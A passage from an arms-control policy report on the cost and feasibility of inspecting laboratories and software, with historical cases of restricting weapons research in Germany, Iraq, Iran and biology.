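Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, compared early estimates with later experience and found that on-site inspections had consistently cost the United States less than predicted. Most of a treaty's costs came between its signing and the first few years after it took effect, when states were destroying weapons and setting up inspections.

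Satellites and other remote sensors cost far more than inspections, but governments had bought them mainly to watch their enemies, so arms control officials treated them as free. No such equipment already existed for looking inside laboratories. Inspectors would have to make many visits, paid for from the treaty's own budget.

After the Cold War, even small sums became controversial. Congress's auditors criticised the Pentagon for flying inspectors to Europe in military aircraft, which had added about $3 million to the cost of a treaty on conventional forces. Permanent monitoring at missile factory gates, introduced by the INF Treaty, lost favour because it cost a lot for what it revealed. The IAEA's inspection budget had hardly grown since 1984, though the agency had more sites and nuclear material to check.

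The recent figures in the table suggest roughly what laboratory inspections might cost. They are approximate, and the two organisations do different work.

| | IAEA nuclear safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About €150 million | About €80 million for the whole organisation |
| Sites open to inspection | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | About 5,000 industrial sites |
| Visits in a typical year | About 3,000 | 200 to 240 at industrial sites |
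| Budget divided by visits | About €50,000 | About €350,000 |

The OPCW's figure greatly overstates the cost of an industrial inspection, because the same budget pays for laboratories, training and investigations of chemical attacks, among other things. The IAEA's figure includes cameras, sample analysis and the study of satellite images. IAEA inspectors also return to many sites several times a year, whereas the OPCW's rate averages about one visit per industrial site every twenty years, though it visits the riskiest sites much more often.

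A new organisation that visited 10,000 biological laboratories once a year, at the IAEA's average cost per visit, would need about €500 million, more than three times what the IAEA spends on safeguards. Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of monitoring negligible, and this sum is tiny compared with the $2.7 trillion they give for world military spending in 2016. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, now has only about $2 million a year and a permanent staff of four. Governments could easily afford the inspections if they thought them worthwhile, but so far they have not been willing to pay for anything close to that.

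Coe and Vaynman support their view with the example of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion at what they call a modest cost. The group had more than a thousand staff and spent hundreds of millions of dollars in one country. That was little compared with the cost of the war. But the search is a poor guide to inspections under a treaty, because the group worked under a military occupation, with the old government gone and many of its scientists in custody.

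A large inspectorate would also need people who can recognise illicit work. The first American and British teams in the Soviet Union had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and few had experience of verification. An organisation making 10,000 visits a year would have to recruit hundreds of microbiologists and engineers, many of them from the companies and defence laboratories it would inspect. Staff at the inspected laboratories would have to prepare records, escort the visitors and sometimes stop work.

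A government can work out what it will pay its inspectors, but the harm from lost secrets is harder to estimate. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment tried to find out whether the United States gained more information from inspecting others than it gave away, and could not get a clear answer. Krass doubted that anyone had made the comparison, because a rival's weapon and a company's trade secret have no common unit of measurement.

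## Research done on computers

Inspectors in a laboratory can count the fermenters and take samples. But scientists now do much of their research on computers, from simulating warheads to finding security flaws in other people's programs, which may leave inspectors nothing to count. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran deal and possible military dimensions* points out that a country can hide computer modelling of a nuclear weapon much more easily than uranium enrichment.

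Software is very easy to copy, move, change or delete. A scientist can send a program abroad in seconds, save it under another name, or erase it when an inspector asks to visit. Most programs also run on ordinary computers, so an office where someone is simulating a bomb looks like any other.

The code itself may not reveal what the user wants it for. MCNP, a program from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, follows imaginary neutrons through a model of an object. It uses random numbers to decide whether each neutron escapes, disappears into a nucleus or splits one. From many such histories it can estimate the multiplication factor,

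k = neutrons in one generation / neutrons in the generation before.

The value of k is 1 in a steadily running reactor and well above 1 in an exploding bomb. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) notes that many Western universities and research institutes use MCNP, which has numerous civilian applications. Users run the same program for a reactor or a bomb, changing only the input file that describes the shapes and materials. They can delete that file after the calculation.

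### Four questions about a program

An inspector who suspects that a computer holds banned software must answer four questions, and answering one may help little with the others.

| Question | Evidence that can help | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program exist? | Files, purchases, publications that describe its results | The owner can delete, rename or encrypt the files |
| What does it do? | Source code, manuals, test runs | One program can serve many purposes |
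| Has anyone run it? | Logs, saved results, input files | The operator controls all of these |
| Is this the only copy? | Almost none | Searching one computer reveals little about others |

Inspectors can recognise a known program by its cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. But changing one character of a file changes its hash, so anyone who edits a banned program slightly can evade a search for its hash.

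Working out what an unfamiliar program does is harder. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs compute. Specialists analyse particular programs every day, but nobody can build a perfect automatic detector for banned ones.

No inspection can establish that a copy of a program is the only one. Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because removing a kilogram from a building leaves less inside, but a program can be copied and taken elsewhere while the original stays in place. To prove that it had destroyed every copy, a government would have to open all its computers to inspectors, including those that hold unrelated secrets, and the inspectors could still miss a copy on a memory stick.

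### Section T of the Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its best-known limits concerned uranium and centrifuges, but Section T covered work on weapons design, some of which needs no nuclear material. EEAS's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments* bars Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

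Section T also restricts systems that detonate explosives at many points, cameras and X-ray machines for studying such explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran could use the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes if the work was open to monitoring and approved by the Joint Commission, a committee of the parties. The ban on computer models has no such exception and does not mention monitoring.

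Because the negotiators included "acquiring", inspectors do not have to prove that anyone ran a banned model. But the negotiators did not specify who would look for such models. Other parts of the agreement often set out what Iran must declare or let the IAEA see, but Section T does not mention the agency. Murphy (2017), in *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*, reported that Russia therefore held that the IAEA had no authority to check compliance with the section.

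Western governments and the IAEA disagreed with Russia. In a resolution included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the UN Security Council had asked the agency's director general to carry out "the necessary verification and monitoring of Iran's nuclear-related commitments". Section T is in the annex that lists those commitments, so their reading is the more natural one. Russia also had a broader concern. It had long resisted letting the agency expand into disarmament, as Blanc explains in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017).

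Even with a mandate, inspectors would still have needed a way to find a computer model. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, told a congressional hearing in 2015 that such items were "extremely difficult to verify" and had no "easy signature to spot", according to Sherman. Two years later the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said "our tools are limited". Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) quotes him as saying that he saw no commitment in Section T to submit declarations or ensure access. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017) reported that Amano later suggested a baseline declaration from Iran would help.

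Critics wanted the agency to explain what it was doing to verify Section T. Albright (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, found no mention of the section in the agency's quarterly reports from January 2016 to March 2017. In June 2017 the agency added a general sentence saying that verification continued. Albright could not tell whether inspectors had checked anything or had simply read Iranian publications. He wanted Iran to declare the relevant equipment and sites and to give inspectors access to military bases.

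Blanc thought these complaints were exaggerated. The agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work under the Additional Protocol, and another part of the agreement let it request access to suspicious sites. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading. He also opposed a detailed list of banned equipment, because it might in effect permit Iran to work just below the specified limits.

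Brookings conceded that a declaration would be valuable but saw an advantage in a broad ban, because if evidence of the banned work appeared, other governments could confront Iran without first arguing about its intentions. This argument is stronger for equipment than for software. Inspectors can measure an unapproved high-speed camera, but a neutron calculation breaks the rule only if it simulates a nuclear explosive device, so governments can still dispute its purpose.

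The procedure for visiting undeclared sites was also poorly suited to software. The IAEA had to explain its concern and ask for clarification before requesting access. The two sides then had 14 days to agree, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise, and Iran had three more to comply, or 24 days in all. Traces of uranium would probably survive that long, but someone could replace a hard disk in minutes. The agency also had to name a location, and software need not stay in one place.

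Iran's intent was again in question in June 2024, when Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* reported that American and Israeli agencies were studying information about new Iranian modelling. Some officials in each country found it worrying, while others called it a "blip" that did not indicate a change of policy. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes a similar split before the attacks on Iran in June 2025. American and Israeli analysts shared intelligence that included advanced modelling, but the Americans wanted more conclusive signs of weapons work, while the Israelis favoured early action.

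Publications did not settle the matter either. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright searched several hundred recent Iranian papers, examined 157 closely and concluded that Iran was probably violating Section T. But they had picked the papers for their possible relevance to weapons, and they acknowledge that some calculations are standard in reactor design. Iran would publish many such papers even if it had no interest in a bomb. They also suggest that a weapons programme could give pieces of its work to students who did not know the purpose. That is possible, but almost any set of papers would be consistent with it.

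Gorwitz and colleagues write that nobody seriously implemented Section T and that some of its designers thought it could not be verified. Iran has blocked all monitoring specific to the agreement since February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, so the IAEA had about five years to try to verify compliance with Section T.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

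Other governments have tried to define a dangerous kind of software by its technical functions. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and, under their own laws, require a licence to export them. The arrangement does not ban the underlying research and cannot bind its members, so its history provides more evidence about defining software than about inspecting it.

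Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the controls to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add controls related to "intrusion software". The definition covered software that evaded monitoring tools or defeated a device's protections, and that also either extracted data or altered a program's normal operation to make it carry out outside instructions.

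The controls applied to the software used to manage intrusion software, but not to intrusion software itself. Access Now gives the example of FinFisher and Hacking Team, two suppliers of spying tools. The controls covered the software their customers used to manage the program that infected a target's phone, but not the program itself. Members also agreed to control the "technology" needed to develop intrusion software, and this part of the rule caused much of the trouble.

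Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product. To convince the company, the researcher may send a proof of concept, which is a short program that exploits the flaw, and explain how it works. An attacker could use the same explanation to break into the product. Under the rule the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, the researcher might have needed a licence to send the explanation.

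The proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), explicitly included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, and could also have demanded the relevant source code. The department asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research and received 264 comments.

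Symantec and FireEye, two security companies, said the definition covered ordinary protective products, some of which "hook" into a system and modify its code. In The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American negotiators, called the rule's aims "noble" but said it would stop defenders from exchanging information they needed to analyse flaws and malicious software. Even Privacy International, a campaign group that had pressed Britain to restrict exports of spying software, admitted in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that legitimate research was often difficult to distinguish.

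The companies had sales to protect, but independent researchers and human rights groups also opposed the proposal. Some of their complaints were about the American version, which removed existing exemptions for commercial software and offered none for security research. But the problem with "technology" was in the international text, so the United States could not fix it just by rewriting its own rule.

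The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to get the international text narrowed in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The new version applied to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower category than any software that operated or communicated with it. It exempted updates authorised by a system's owner and technology that people shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, though governments kept the right to check that the sharing was for those purposes.

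The United States issued a rule on exports of cybersecurity items in October 2021, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), and made it final the following May, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022). The bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explains that published software and research are exempt. Many other exports need no licence either, but this exception is narrower for government customers in certain countries, and it does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission.

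The final American rule, issued more than eight years after the 2013 agreement, depended heavily on who would receive the software and what they would do with it. This test resembles the general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is easier to apply to exports because the seller usually knows the customer. An inspector who finds the same program on a government computer may have only the government's word about its purpose.

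### What inspectors can still check

Supercomputers are easier to find than software. They need a building, a lot of electricity, cooling and thousands of processors that somebody has to buy. Whether it helps to watch them depends on the size of the calculation:

time needed = number of operations / operations per second.

A computer that performs a trillion operations a second can finish a calculation of 10¹⁸ operations in about 12 days, but a calculation of 10²⁴ operations would take it more than 30,000 years. Monitoring large machines could therefore restrict the second calculation but not the first. The largest AI training runs require even more operations, which is why some proposals would monitor AI chips. Weapons modelling can require much less computing. American designers in the 1960s used computers far slower than a modern phone, though they could also check their results with nuclear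 tests.

Inspectors can also ask the operator of a large computer to keep a log that is hard to alter later. The computer calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is the hash formula. If the operator gives inspectors the latest hash every day, it cannot change an old entry without causing a mismatch. The entries themselves can stay secret until there is a dispute. But an operator can write a false entry in the first place, or do the work on a computer that inspectors do not know about.

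Inspectors may learn more from people and documents than from the computers. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The agency based this on intelligence from member states, Iranian publications and meetings with Iranian experts, and IAEA (2015) describes no inspection of the programs or computers. Iran denied having done any such modelling. It said that some publications on neutron calculations came from a researcher's doctoral work, and showed the agency the thesis. The agency noticed that Iranian publications shared some wording and dimensions with the studies described in the intelligence.

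Iran said that its modelling of high explosives was for conventional weapons and refused to discuss the details. The agency accepted that some of this modelling could have conventional uses, and described the nuclear calculations as "incomplete and fragmented". The investigation took years and needed much help from other countries' intelligence services. Its finding is good evidence that investigators can reconstruct past computer work, but does little to show that they could detect such work as it happened.

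Physical evidence gave the IAEA more to examine at Parchin, a military site where it suspected explosives experiments. Commercial satellite images showed workers altering the main building and demolishing five other structures after the agency asked to visit in 2012. Samples from the site, which the agency analysed in 2015, did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives. The clean-up seriously hindered the investigation, but outsiders could see it in satellite images, which would not show someone deleting computer files.

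A government could let foreign specialists review its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Besides reading it, the reviewers would have to turn it into a working program on their own equipment, compare that program's hash with the hash of the program in use, and run tests. Even then, they could miss a secret entrance added by the tool that turns source code into a program. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how such a tool could do this without leaving any sign in the source code of either the program or the tool.

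In 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists with British security clearance thoroughly reviewed its source code. Huawei had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Yet in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the specialists could not be confident that the code they had read was exactly the code behind the software in British networks. Huawei's way of building its software was too complicated to reproduce reliably.

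Mathematical proof can establish more than testing can. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. A treaty would need an equally exact specification of what software must not do. Engineers can specify that a program never sends data over a network, but nobody has an equivalent specification for "cannot help to design a bomb", because a general program such as MCNP can help with a reactor or a bomb depending on its input.

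Code review is most useful when the parties already agree on which program should be running and on which machine, such as the software in a monitoring camera. It is much less useful for finding secret research, since a government can submit one program for review and run another elsewhere. This is one reason for pessimism about agreements on cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe put in their "dead zone" with biotechnology. Inspectors would have to search widely through military and commercial networks, and could learn how to attack them in the process.

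## Cases in which research was restricted

Governments have occasionally restricted research despite these difficulties. Victors have imposed limits on defeated countries, and a few groups of states have accepted limits by treaty. Governments and scientists have also restrained research at home.

### Allied controls on German science

At the end of the Second World War, the Allies feared that German scientists would help their country rearm. On 29 April 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet commanders who jointly governed occupied Germany issued the Control Council's *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research* (1946). It banned applied research of a "wholly or primarily military nature" and applied research on listed subjects, including nuclear physics, rockets, jet engines, aerodynamics and ship construction. Scientists needed written permission to work on subjects in a second list.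 These rules also stopped much civilian engineering.

The law restricted basic research less. It banned basic research that was wholly or primarily military, but allowed the rest unless it needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research. A physicist could therefore work on nuclear theory but probably not build a large particle accelerator. Officials could enforce the rule about installations by looking at the apparatus, without having to judge the physicist's purpose. In Japan, the American army applied the same idea more crudely in November 1945, when it destroyed the country's cyclotrons. The US War Department soon admitted that this was a mistake.

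German institutes needed authorisation to do any research. The Control Council required them to report every four months on each problem under study, its possible uses, the person in charge and the source of the money, with enough data for a specialist to check the results. Commanders could inspect the institutes and demand their accounts. The Control Council set penalties that ranged from prison to, in serious cases, death. CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a complete set of the reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948, so institutes filed them, though this does not show that the reports were truthful.

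*Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019) describes how British officials worried less about secret laboratories than about a gap they had found in the law, which controlled research institutes but not unemployed scientists. In July 1946 a British board warned that these scientists would find "a ready market for their services" with the Russians. It considered imprisoning the most valuable ones permanently, but decided this was impractical. Officials increasingly thought that the best way to keep scientists out of Soviet hands was to give them good research jobs in western Germany. By 1948 scientists there had better access to books and equipment, and Marshall Plan money was available for research, including some on military subjects.

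Money also mattered, because the British zone had cost Britain about £140 million in its first two years and a country without applied science would struggle to support itself. But Hall attributes the change mainly to fear of the Soviet Union. Although Britain had the legal power to restrict German research and could send inspectors anywhere in its zone, it relaxed the restrictions because it no longer saw Germany as the main threat.

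After the West German state was founded in 1949, the western Allies kept powers over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research", under the occupation rules printed in the Federal Register (1949). That September a new research law, No. 23, took effect in the American area. Samuel Allison, whom Leitenberg quotes, thought a military governor would struggle to apply it, and he also disliked its list of subjects, which began with nuclear physics. The first objection is strong against a rule based on purpose but weaker against a limit on large installations or a list of subjects.

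West Germany regained its sovereignty in May 1955, but the Allied bans on building reactors and producing uranium metal formally ended only on 1 January 1960, according to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*. In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had already promised that the country would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Once West Germany could negotiate the limits, they applied to manufacture rather than research, as in most treaties.

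### The ban on nuclear research in Iraq

In 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Its *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with any related "research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". Iraq then hid much of its work on uranium enrichment. In August the Council responded with Resolution 707, which ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry.

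*UN Security Council resolutions 687, 707 and 715 and their implications* (Gsponer, Hurni and Klement, 1997) reprints the list of restricted activities used to implement the resolutions. Resolution 687 banned research on bomb design, enrichment and plutonium separation. Resolution 707 extended the ban to all types of reactors, fusion experiments and particle accelerators. It also covered research on the physical and chemical properties of isotopes, unless the work served a permitted use.

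Most arms control treaties allow research unless it has a hostile purpose, but the UN Security Council allowed Iraq to do nuclear research only for a short list of harmless uses. It avoided the problem of dual use by banning other peaceful nuclear research too. Inspectors did not have to work out why Iraqi physicists wanted an accelerator, because Iraq was not allowed to have one.

Gsponer and colleagues proposed using the list as the basis for a worldwide definition of nuclear work that could lead to weapons. They acknowledged the reasonable objection that the Council's orders to one country should not bind others. The proposal is also difficult in practice, because the dozens of countries that run accelerators and research reactors would have to give up much of their physics research. Iraq had to accept the restrictions because it had just lost a war and could not sell its oil freely until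 it complied.

The ban seems to have worked. Inspectors destroyed or removed the main equipment, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily declined. But bombing, sanctions and inspections all contributed, so nobody can say how much the ban on research achieved by itself. Some of the knowledge survived. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on centrifuges, kept designs and sample parts buried in his Baghdad garden until he handed them to the Americans in 2003. The Security Council lifted the nuclear restrictions in December 2010, more than seven years after Saddam's fall.

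### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed a worldwide limit on weapons research. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country at the United Nations, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The authority would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could continue other nuclear research, subject to licences and inspection.

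The idea came from a report that David Lilienthal, Robert Oppenheimer and three other advisers had written for the State Department that spring. The advisers thought inspectors could not police national nuclear programmes, because they would constantly have to guess the purpose of legal work, and able scientists would find the job dull. If the authority alone could do dangerous work, any national bomb laboratory would break the rules simply by existing. The authority's scientists would also need to do weapons research to recognise it elsewhere.

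This was an ingenious answer to the problem of intent. It did less to expose secret research, because a few theorists could still have designed a bomb in an ordinary office. But they could not have built one without uranium or plutonium, and the authority would have controlled both. The ban on research therefore depended on the control of materials.

The Soviet Union rejected the order of events in the American proposals, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were working. It wanted a treaty that banned nuclear weapons and destroyed existing ones within three months. It also refused to give up its veto over punishments or to let foreigners own part of its industry. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted them.

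The Soviet Union had a bomb project by then and tested its first weapon in August 1949. American scientists knew how to make a bomb and would have kept that knowledge even if their government had scrapped all its bombs. A ban on national research would have preserved that advantage, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse it, however good the inspections were.

### Research bans in nuclear-weapon-free zones

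African and Central Asian states have accepted bans on nuclear weapons research without having lost a war. In Article 3 of the *Pelindaba Treaty*, which covers Africa, each party promises "not to conduct research on" any nuclear explosive device "by any means anywhere", and not to seek or receive help with such research. The Central Asian treaty, which Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed in 2006, uses almost the same words. Both treaties took effect in 2009, the African one on 15 July, according to the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba*.

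The wording is unusual even among treaties of this kind. The treaties that set up the earlier zones in Latin America and the South Pacific do not mention research in their main prohibitions. Neither does the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although its parties reject nuclear weapons altogether.

The parties have no special way to check the research bans. Both treaties rely on IAEA inspections, and the Central Asian one also requires each party to adopt the Additional Protocol. Even so, an official in either zone could commission calculations for a bomb without having to declare them.

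States could accept an unverified ban because they had little interest in nuclear weapons. South Africa had dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Kazakhstan had sent the last of its Soviet warheads to Russia by 1995. The ban also allows civilian nuclear research, so these governments gave up little by promising not to study bombs.

Libya signed the African treaty in April 1996 but wanted a nuclear weapon, and it soon began buying centrifuges from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which also supplied documents on how to build a bomb. In October 2003 American and British intelligence helped to stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts, which exposed the programme, and Libya gave it up that December. The treaty was not yet in force, so Libya could argue that the research ban did not formally bind it, but signing had plainly not restrained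 it.

### Limits on Iranian centrifuges

The 2015 agreement with Iran contained a more detailed limit on research. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes, and a better one separates more in a year. Iran could keep developing advanced centrifuges, but for about ten years it could test only small numbers of them with uranium.

| Model | Permitted tests with uranium |
|---|---|
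| IR-4 | One machine, and a linked group of up to ten |
| IR-5 | One machine |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | Single machines and small groups, then up to 30 of each after eight and a half years |

The limits were meant to prevent a rapid breakout. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes roughly 5,000 of them if the starting material is natural uranium. The time needed is

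time = separative work needed / (number of centrifuges × output of each per year).

The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its old IR-1 centrifuges, each of which produced a little under one separative work unit a year. They would have needed about 13 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The same number of IR-6 centrifuges, at an estimated six units each, would have needed about two months. Centrifuge research could therefore shorten the warning time much more than a modest increase in the number of old machines would.

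The limits were also fairly easy to check. Iran had to do all its testing with uranium at one pilot plant at Natanz, and it had to weld the pipes of its groups of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges so that the enriched and depleted gas mixed again. Inspectors tracked the rotor tubes and bellows, parts that Iran needed for every new centrifuge. The IAEA expected its work on the whole agreement to cost about €9 million a year.

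Even these rules led to disagreement. In May 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed as many as 33 IR-6 centrifuges, and the parties had to discuss whether the rules allowed this so early. Inspectors could at least count the centrifuges, but they had nothing comparable to count when checking Section T's ban on computer models of nuclear explosions.

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages, and in September 2019 it dropped the limits on centrifuge research. By April 2021 it was using advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was gaining knowledge it could not unlearn. Under a new agreement, Iran could have shipped its uranium abroad and taken the centrifuges apart,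 but its engineers would have kept their experience. The original agreement had also kept the research teams at work by permitting small tests.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September the three European governments brought back the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted, over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and that a ceasefire followed on 8 April. It also reports that on 18 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum giving them until 17 August to negotiate a final nuclear agreement, and that they missed the deadline.

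Inspections were among the points in dispute. A few days after the signing, an Iranian diplomat ruled out visits to nuclear sites before a final agreement (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared that year. The centrifuge limits had worked while both sides wanted the agreement, but they did not survive afterwards, even though the machines were easy to count.

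### American secrecy law

A government can also restrict research by its own citizens. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the state a monopoly on fissile material and created a category of secret information called "restricted data". Under the 1954 version of the act, which is still in force, the category covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, no matter who works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it.

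The law mainly controls what people may communicate, so it does little to stop someone from studying bomb design in private. In 1964, to test how far such a person could get, the Livermore laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and asked them to design a bomb using only published material. By 1967 they had produced a plutonium bomb design that the laboratory considered credible. They had no plutonium and built nothing, so the experiment tested only whether secrecy could stop someone from designing a bomb.

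Publication is also difficult to stop. In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

Secrecy may still delay a weapons programme by forcing it to repeat other people's work and mistakes. But it has two drawbacks as a model for an international ban. The American government restricted outsiders while its own laboratories kept designing weapons, so it gave up very little. Secrecy also gives a government another reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

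### Moratoria and funding limits in biology

Biologists have sometimes paused research themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg, an American biochemist, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments in the new field of combining DNA from different organisms. They were worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous ones.

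The pause lasted about seven months, and researchers appear to have respected it. It covered a narrow set of experiments, few laboratories had the skills to do them, and the scientists expected to resume their work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the Asilomar rules a condition of its grants. A year later it emerged that a team in San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had approved it, so even a well-supported rule needed some enforcement.

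The Asilomar conference dealt with the risk of accidents in recombinant DNA research, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was by then secretly preparing to use the same techniques to make weapons. A voluntary pause could influence scientists who cared about safety and their colleagues' opinion, but it could not restrain a military programme.

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Flu researchers suspended such work for a year from January 2012. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. The NIH halted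 21 projects, then allowed ten to resume.

The wording required officials to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. In 2016 the NIH had to decide whether the rule covered a project by EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, and its partners in Wuhan, China, who were combining parts of different bat coronaviruses. The NIH decided that the project was not covered because it did not expect the new viruses to be more dangerous, but it told the researchers to stop and report if one grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Officials who controlled the money and could read the full research plan still had trouble applying the rule, and a foreign inspector would have had less information.

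The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a disease agent more harmful or easier to spread. The order ended funding for this work in countries such as China and Iran, and an institution that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The White House had 120 days to write a permanent policy and missed the deadline. Funding rules cost little to enforce, but they don't restrict laboratories with other funding.

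No treaty restricts risky biological research worldwide. The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on it in 2022, but countries don't have to follow it. Smallpox is an exception in practice, because governments have agreed since the 1980s to keep the live virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee reviews proposed experiments, and WHO teams inspect both sites. No other laboratory is supposed to hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material.

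These rules cover only the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, so few scientists need to work with it. The rules still failed to restrain the Soviet weapons programme. In 1991, staff at Koltsovo told foreign visitors that they were studying smallpox, although the only approved Soviet collection was in Moscow. Technology has also made stocks of the virus less important. By 2017, Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post, at a cost of about $100,000.

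Scientists are now trying to stop one line of research before it produces anything dangerous. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The group thought nobody could make one for at least ten years. Their warning shows that experts can sometimes foresee a danger early, and agreement to restrict the work may be easier while no company or army depends on it.

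### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases on four conditions that might make it easier to restrict research.

| Case | Unequal power | Low demand for the weapon | Equipment or material to watch | Narrow definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Unclear under occupation | Large installations | No | Allies relaxed the controls as the Cold War began |
| Iraq | Yes | No | Reactors, accelerators, enrichment equipment | No, but clear | Programme ended; ban lifted in 2010 |
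| Baruch Plan | Partly | No | Mines and plants, little for design work | Yes, for research | Rejected |
| African and Central Asian zones | No | Yes, with Libya an exception | Little for design work | Yes | In force but hardly tested |
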